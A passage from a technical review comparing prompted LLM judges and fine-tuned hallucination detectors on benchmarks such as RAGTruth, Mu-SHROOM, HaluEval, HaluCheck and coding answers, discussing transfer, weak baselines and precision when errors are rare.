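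Some of the judges' false alarms may also be real errors that the annotators missed. When Yu and colleagues re-annotated the test set more broadly, they found about 1,580 faulty responses, 1.68 times as many as before. GPT-4-turbo flagged about 1,970 responses, so its F1 on the new labels could be as high as 0.89. The Llama-2-13B detector flagged only 990, so its F1 could be at most 0.77, even if all of them are faulty. The new labels could therefore reverse the ranking of the two. However, both F1 figures are upper limits, and a language model helped choose which labels to review, which may favour judges.

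Niu and colleagues also used the detector to choose between two models' answers, which is closer to practical use. With Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, accepting only answers in which the detector found no errors cut the share with errors from 52.4% to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 inputs with no acceptable answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the same rule cut the share from 9.8% to 4.8% and left only two inputs without an answer. The detector is clearly useful for this purpose, but Niu and colleagues did not test a prompted judge in the same way, so the results don't show that a fine-tuned detector is the better choice.

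### Mu-SHROOM, where labels are scarce

If fine-tuning helps mainly by teaching the annotators' conventions, its advantage should shrink when they provide few examples. The Mu-SHROOM competition, part of SemEval 2025, asked teams to mark hallucinated spans in answers in 14 languages, but supplied no labelled training data and only a small labelled validation set. It also supplied no context, so teams had to find their own evidence or rely on a model's existing knowledge. The score was intersection over union (IoU).

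Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tested both prompting and fine-tuning in four languages. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with two worked examples and fine-tuned two smaller models on about 48,000 synthetic examples in which Gemini had inserted an error. They retrieved passages from the English Wikipedia as evidence.

| Detector | English | German | Spanish | French | Average IoU |
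| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned, no passages | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted, no passages | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned, with passages | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned, with passages | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted, with passages | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

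Gemini with prompting ties on average with a fine-tuned model of only three billion weights, although Kobus and colleagues conclude that prompting generally works better. Gemini leads in three of the four languages, but two of those leads are tiny. The differences in Spanish and French are large but in opposite directions. Adding retrieved passages raised the average by 0.10 for XLM-RoBERTa and 0.13 for Gemini. Both gains are larger than any difference between Gemini and the fine-tuned models with the same access to passages. XLM-RoBERTa was also at a disadvantage because it could read only one retrieved passage, while Gemini received up to 23.

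The prompted Gemini came first in Spanish, third in English and fifth in German. In French, the team came eleventh with XLM-RoBERTa. Fine-tuning on synthetic data was competitive for other teams too, with Mo and colleagues' detector coming tenth on average among 41 teams. Fine-tuning therefore didn't have the large advantage in this competition that it had on RAGTruth, though the results don't show that prompting is better. One would expect this if the advantage on RAGTruth depends on labels from the same annotators, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

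Mu-SHROOM also provides a more extreme example of a weak baseline. Lee and Yu (2025), in *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, present a detector based on token probabilities. For each token t of the answer, it computes

ratio(t) = log p(t | documents, question, earlier tokens) / log p(t | question, earlier tokens)

and marks the token if the ratio reaches a threshold. If retrieved documents raise a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the ratio is 0.09, which suggests that the documents support it. If they make no difference, the ratio is 1. Lee and Yu tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4, so their detector also marks every word that the documents leave unaffected, including many harmless ones.

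REFIND, which uses retrieved documents, had an average IoU of 0.363 over nine languages. Of its two fine-tuned baselines, FAVA, which learned only from English examples, scored 0.279, and a token classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa found almost nothing, scoring 0.035. But the XLM-RoBERTa that Kobus and colleagues fine-tuned averaged 0.39 in English, German, Spanish and French without retrieved passages, while REFIND averaged 0.35 in the same languages. In English, REFIND scored 0.35, about the same as the 0.36 that Kobus and colleagues got by marking every word that doesn't appear in the retrieved text.

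Kobus and colleagues adjusted the Gemini prompt by hand to match the competition's labels. At first they had the judge mark misspellings, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren", but they dropped this instruction because the annotators often left such errors unmarked. They also found that stricter rules helped the judge mark only the smallest faulty part of an answer. With enough labelled examples, a fine-tuned detector would learn both conventions.

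## How well fine-tuned detectors work on new kinds of text

Most of the high scores so far come from detectors whose training and test examples share a source. In RAGTruth, the same annotators labelled both sets, and the same six models wrote the responses. In practice, people will use a detector on other text, and how well it works there (its transfer) depends on how that text differs from the training data. The table lists the main tests of transfer, roughly from the smallest difference to the largest.

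| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | TRIVIA+ without its longest examples | Long TRIVIA+ examples | Length |
| RL4HS-7B | Two RAGTruth tasks | The third task | Task |
| SOPO-4B | RAGTruth | Four other benchmarks | Dataset and annotators |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3 | HaluCheck | Three other benchmarks | How the errors arose |
| LettuceDetect-large | RAGTruth | Code answers | Domain |

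### Longer contexts

In the TRIVIA+ experiments in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B loses much more F1 on long contexts than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge does. Mistral's lack of long training examples may not fully explain this, because SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training, loses slightly more than Mistral when run with Claude. Its F1 falls from 0.739 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.508 for contexts over 5,000.

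The cutoff may be part of the problem. Mistral and SelfCheckGPT give each answer a number, and the researchers chose one cutoff per detector for contexts of all lengths. On long contexts, Mistral and two versions of SelfCheckGPT all score between 0.504 and 0.508. If 35% of the long examples are faulty, as in the whole dataset, flagging every answer would score 0.52. These detectors may be flagging far too many long examples, and a separate cutoff for long contexts might recover some of the loss.

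The prompted judges' results fit this explanation fairly well. The automatically optimised prompt, which makes Claude more likely to flag an answer, falls to 0.535 on long contexts, compared with 0.621 for the hand-written prompt. But the hand-written prompt also drops by 0.09, so long contexts are probably harder for every kind of detector.

### A task left out of training

Su and colleagues trained a version of RL4HS-7B on two of the three RAGTruth tasks and tested it on the third, repeating this for each task. On every held-out task, the model did better than GPT-4o-mini and the general reasoning models they compared it with, including Qwen3-14B. They conclude that general reasoning ability is not enough and that a detector needs to learn reasoning specifically for detecting hallucinations.

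The models in this comparison are weak baselines. Among Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B and GPT-4o-mini, the best span-level F1 was 38.4 on summaries, 30.6 on question answering and 34.8 on restaurant overviews. The comparison leaves out o3, which scored at least ten points higher on every task in the same paper. The test shows that some of the training carries over to a new task, but not that the detector would still beat a strong judge on that task.

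The detector may have carried over something other than reasoning to the new task. The annotators and the six answering models stayed the same, so it could have learned how much these annotators tend to mark and applied that. A supervised detector trained on the same two tasks would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the comparison does not include one.

Some labelling rules apply to only one kind of text, so a detector can't learn them from training data of other kinds. In RAGTruth, the rule that an empty field means "unknown" accounts for about 18% of the spans in overviews and none in the other tasks. A detector trained only on summaries and answers therefore sees no examples of the rule, and the prompt for RL4HS doesn't include it either.

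### Other datasets

Dong and colleagues tested SOPO, which they had trained on RAGTruth, on four other benchmarks. They ran the same test on detectors trained with plain GRPO and with CAPO, the variant that gives clean examples less weight. Each score is an average over ten test runs.

| Benchmark | Measure | SOPO | CAPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PsiloQA, English | Span-level F1 | 73.9 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
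| Math-Shepherd | Span-level F1 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| LLM-AggreFact | Balanced accuracy | 75.9 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| HaluEval | Accuracy | 69.8 | 69.2 | 67.5 |

SOPO scores highest on all four datasets, but some of its leads are small. Against GRPO, the 95% interval for the difference lies wholly above zero on LLM-AggreFact and HaluEval and barely includes zero on the other two. Against CAPO, it lies wholly above zero only on Math-Shepherd and HaluEval. When Dong and colleagues stopped SOPO early to match GRPO's computation, it fell 0.12 points behind CAPO on both LLM-AggreFact and HaluEval, and the interval for its difference from CAPO was not wholly above zero on any dataset. The teacher's hints therefore seem to help a little on new data compared with plain GRPO, but they have no reliable advantage over CAPO.

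The absolute scores matter more for transfer than the gaps between three closely related detectors. Dong and colleagues do not report scores for a prompted judge or a supervised detector on these benchmarks, but other papers give some reference points.

SOPO seems to transfer very well to PsiloQA. Without any PsiloQA examples, it reaches a span-level F1 of 73.9, about the same as the 73.2 of the Qwen-2B detector that Kovács and colleagues trained partly on PsiloQA. The comparison is loose, because their score covers 14 languages and SOPO's covers only English. Errors in PsiloQA and RAGTruth differ in length and frequency, so SOPO's higher score on PsiloQA than on RAGTruth (63.3) does not mean that it works better on unfamiliar data.

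LLM-AggreFact is a collection of datasets in which a detector judges whether a document supports a claim. Dong and colleagues left out RAGTruth. On ten of these datasets, SOPO's balanced accuracy is 75.9%, close to the MiniCheck model's 74.7%.

The results on HaluEval are less favourable. SOPO is right 69.8% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. On HaluEval's question-answering part, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge reached 81.5% and the Mistral-7B trained on HaluEval reached 99.6%. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because SOPO's score is an overall one and may include HaluEval's other tasks. But SOPO had not seen the dataset, and its 30-point gap from the trained Mistral-7B is what one would expect if the Mistral-7B had learned to recognise ChatGPT's style in the wrong answers.

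The Math-Shepherd score is the least informative about how well a detector checks a response against a source. The detector reads a mathematical problem with a worked solution and marks the wrong steps, so it has to check the reasoning rather than look for support in a document. Dong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge each step of 1,000 solutions and kept only the 614 where it agreed with every original label. This removes wrong labels, but it probably removes many difficult cases too. About 44% of the remaining steps are wrong, so marking every step as wrong would score roughly 61.

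### Ready-made detectors on other RAG data

Many users will download a detector and run it on their own data without further training. Sardana compared five methods on six datasets, also without further training. Three of them, HHEM, Prometheus 2 and Lynx, are trained detectors. The fourth prompts GPT-4o-mini to act as a judge. The fifth, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), is built on a general model, here also GPT-4o-mini. It combines the model's judgement of its own answer with its token probabilities and the consistency of several sampled answers.

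TLM, the tool that did best, is a Cleanlab product. The paper lists Sardana's affiliation as San Jose State University, but Cleanlab hosts the study's code and one of its datasets, so the comparison may not be independent of the company.

| Dataset | Subject | Best detectors | Lynx included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA | Calculations from financial reports | TLM and the GPT-4o-mini judge | Yes |
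| ELI5 | Simple explanations | Prometheus 2 and TLM | Yes |
| FinanceBench | Company filings | TLM and the GPT-4o-mini judge | No |
| PubmedQA | Medical abstracts | Prometheus 2 and TLM | No |
| CovidQA | Research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus 2 and the judge | No |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic | TLM, then the judge | No |

Sardana left Lynx out for four datasets because they were in its training data. On the two datasets that were new to it, Lynx was not among the best. It also raised many false alarms on the medical answers in the Zanzibar system.

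The other trained detectors did well on some subjects and badly on others. Prometheus 2 was among the best for explanations and medical text. On DROP, where a typical question is which team scored the fewest points in the first half, only TLM and the judge were of much use. Sardana suggests that specially trained models may not understand complicated financial questions as well as a general model. This is plausible, because a detector has to do the arithmetic itself to check whether the answer is right.

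The labels in this study record whether an answer was correct, which is not quite the same as whether the source supports it. One ELI5 answer places nitrogen-fixing bacteria in the roots of "corn and wheat", but the passage names leguminous plants, so the answer is both incorrect and unsupported. An answer that accurately repeats the passage without addressing the question would also count as incorrect here, but a detector trained to check support, such as HHEM or Lynx, should not flag it.

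### Errors that arose in a different way

Qiu and colleagues tested whether training on injected errors helps with errors from other sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on HaluCheck, with separate training sets for Chinese text, English text and English agent trajectories (records of an AI agent's steps, including tool use). The trained models improved at detecting, locating and correcting errors on HaluCheck's own test set.

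They then ran the same models on three outside benchmarks:

- For English text, they used questions and evidence from HaluEval, with 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones that a language model wrote on request.
- For Chinese text, they took 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated answers from C-Faith, a question-answering benchmark.
- For agents, they used all 693 trajectories in AgentHallu, of which 443 contain a hallucination.

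Training improved the results on Chinese text but made them worse on English text and on agent trajectories. Qiu and colleagues think the outside benchmarks contain different kinds of error in more complicated settings.

Only AgentHallu consists of natural errors, so only the agent result tests whether detectors trained on injected errors also work on natural ones. The English result is in some ways more worrying, because a language model made the errors in both the training data and the test data, following different instructions in each. If the detectors had learned to check facts in general, this difference should not have left them worse than before training.

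Qiu and colleagues also ran 14 general models, without fine-tuning, on HaluCheck and on sets of natural errors. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the two was 0.95 for English text but only 0.17 for agent trajectories. Injected errors can therefore be a good way to rank general models on English text. But we can infer little from this about a detector fine-tuned on HaluCheck, because it may have learned peculiarities of the dataset that the general models had no chance to learn.

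### Code

LettuceDetect-large was trained only on RAGTruth, and its span-level F1 is 0.589 there but 0.172 on coding answers. Kovács and colleagues compared it with general models and with two detectors whose training data included code. Nemotron-3-Ultra is an NVIDIA model with 550 billion weights. The "text marked" column is again recall divided by precision.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Text marked | Span-level F1 | Response-level F1 |
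| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LettuceDetect-large, trained on prose | 0.112 | 0.373 | 3.3 times | 0.172 | 0.684 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general prompt | 0.108 | 0.665 | 6.2 times | 0.186 | 0.655 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, code prompt | 0.132 | 0.589 | 4.5 times | 0.216 | 0.700 |
| gpt-oss-120b, code prompt | 0.135 | 0.501 | 3.7 times | 0.212 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, trained on code too | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.7 times | 0.508 | 0.770 |
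| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, trained on code too | 0.596 | 0.609 | 1.0 times | 0.602 | 0.835 |

The first four detectors have response-level F1 scores between 0.655 and 0.700, close to the 0.67 that flagging every answer would give. They can hardly tell a faulty coding answer from a correct one, let alone find the error.

The judges' main mistake is to flag correct new code. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to make a download function try three times before giving up. The correct answer includes this line:

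`for attempt in range(3):`

A judge that looks for this line in the old file will find no match. To judge the line properly, the model has to check its behaviour against the request, which asks for three attempts, and check any existing functions that the code calls against the files. When the answer is prose, comparing it with the source usually covers both checks.

Kovács and colleagues ran a small check of a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. When the context showed only part of a file, the judge made a related mistake by treating a missing definition as evidence that the name in the answer was made up.

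A prompt that explained the coding task helped Nemotron only slightly. Precision rose from 0.108 to 0.132, so about 13% of the characters it marked were labelled as hallucinations, up from 11%. Recall fell from 0.665 to 0.589. Nemotron marked less text overall, but still more than four times as much as was labelled.

Very narrow labels make these span scores look worse. If the line above had `range(5)`, only the 5 would be wrong. A judge that flagged the whole line would find the error, but its precision on that line would be 1/24, or 0.04. Narrow labels cannot explain the poor response-level scores, though, because span boundaries don't affect them.

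With the general prompt, gpt-oss-120b does much worse on code and tool output than on other text. Its span-level F1 is 0.18 on code and 0.33 on tool output, compared with 0.60 on scientific papers, 0.67 on software documentation and 0.66 on Wikipedia pages, where the errors are also injected. The trained Qwen detector scores higher on all five, by 0.15 on papers and 0.43 on code.

Length may also be part of the problem for LettuceDetect-large, because its training inputs had at most 4,096 tokens and a coding example can be much longer. But LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, a somewhat smaller classifier that reads up to 8,192 tokens, scores 0.508 after training on the mixed data. Most of the difference between 0.172 and 0.508 probably comes from the training examples.

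The Qwen detector scored 0.602 on examples from 12 code repositories after training on examples from 35 others. This tests it on new repositories but not on a new kind of text, because the same model, Gemma 4 31B, inserted the errors in both sets under the same instructions. The correct answers are real fixes from GitHub, so human developers wrote most of the code around the errors. A detector could therefore learn to notice where the code switches from human-written to model-written, a clue that would not exist when a coding assistant writes the whole answer, including the mistakes.

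Such clues probably don't explain the whole score. If they were obvious, the detector should have classified responses almost perfectly, as Mistral-7B did on HaluEval, but its response-level F1 on code is 0.835. The hardest examples for the detector include wrong fields and conditions that use real names from the repository, which suggests that it relies partly on comparing names with the evidence. It is unknown how much of the 0.602 would remain on a coding assistant's natural mistakes.

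### Responses from newer models

RAGTruth's responses date from 2023, and the tests above provide little evidence of how a detector trained on them would handle a current model's responses. The unnamed commercial model in TRIVIA+ and the GPT-4o that answered Sardana's financial questions are both from 2024. Kovács and colleagues used answers from Qwen 3.6, a 2026 model, but inserted the errors afterwards. Qiu and colleagues had recent models insert the errors in HaluCheck. Both datasets therefore contain up-to-date writing, but not mistakes that a model made by accident.

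Newer models could cause problems for detectors in two ways. First, they make fewer errors, which lowers a detector's precision. If the Llama-2-13B detector kept its recall and false-alarm rate from RAGTruth, its precision would change as follows.

| Share of responses with an error | Precision of the Llama-2-13B detector |
| --- | --- |
| 35% (the RAGTruth test set) | 77% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 11% |

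Second, the remaining errors may be harder to detect. The same detector already misses nearly all subtle conflicts. If stronger models mostly stop inventing opening hours but still make mistakes like the one about the ultrasound weeks, its recall would fall too. Sardana raises the same concern about all detectors trained on the errors of particular models, and points out that one can simply switch a prompted judge to a newer model.

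A direct test would need people to mark the errors that several 2026 models make naturally on RAGTruth's inputs. Keeping the tasks and annotation guidelines the same would isolate the effect of the newer models.

### Choosing between two responses

A detector that flags too much can still be useful for comparing two responses. When Niu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and chose the response with fewer flagged spans, 185 of the 450 chosen responses (41.1%) contained hallucinations. When they accepted only responses with no flagged spans, about 63 of 328 (19.3%) did.

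Both rules picked an unflagged response whenever there was one, so they should have made about the same number of mistakes on those 328 inputs. That leaves about 122 faulty choices for the 122 inputs where the detector flagged both responses, which means even the better-looking response was almost always faulty. The stricter rule does better mainly because it selects neither response in those cases.

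This was an easy setting for the detector because its training data also included responses from both models. On unfamiliar text, the two rules would probably fail differently. If the detector flagged nearly everything, as LettuceDetect-large seems to do with code, the stricter rule would accept almost nothing. The comparison could still work if faulty answers got more marks than correct ones. One could test this by giving the detector pairs of answers to the same coding request, one correct and one faulty, and checking whether it marks more of the faulty one more often than the 50% expected from random choice.
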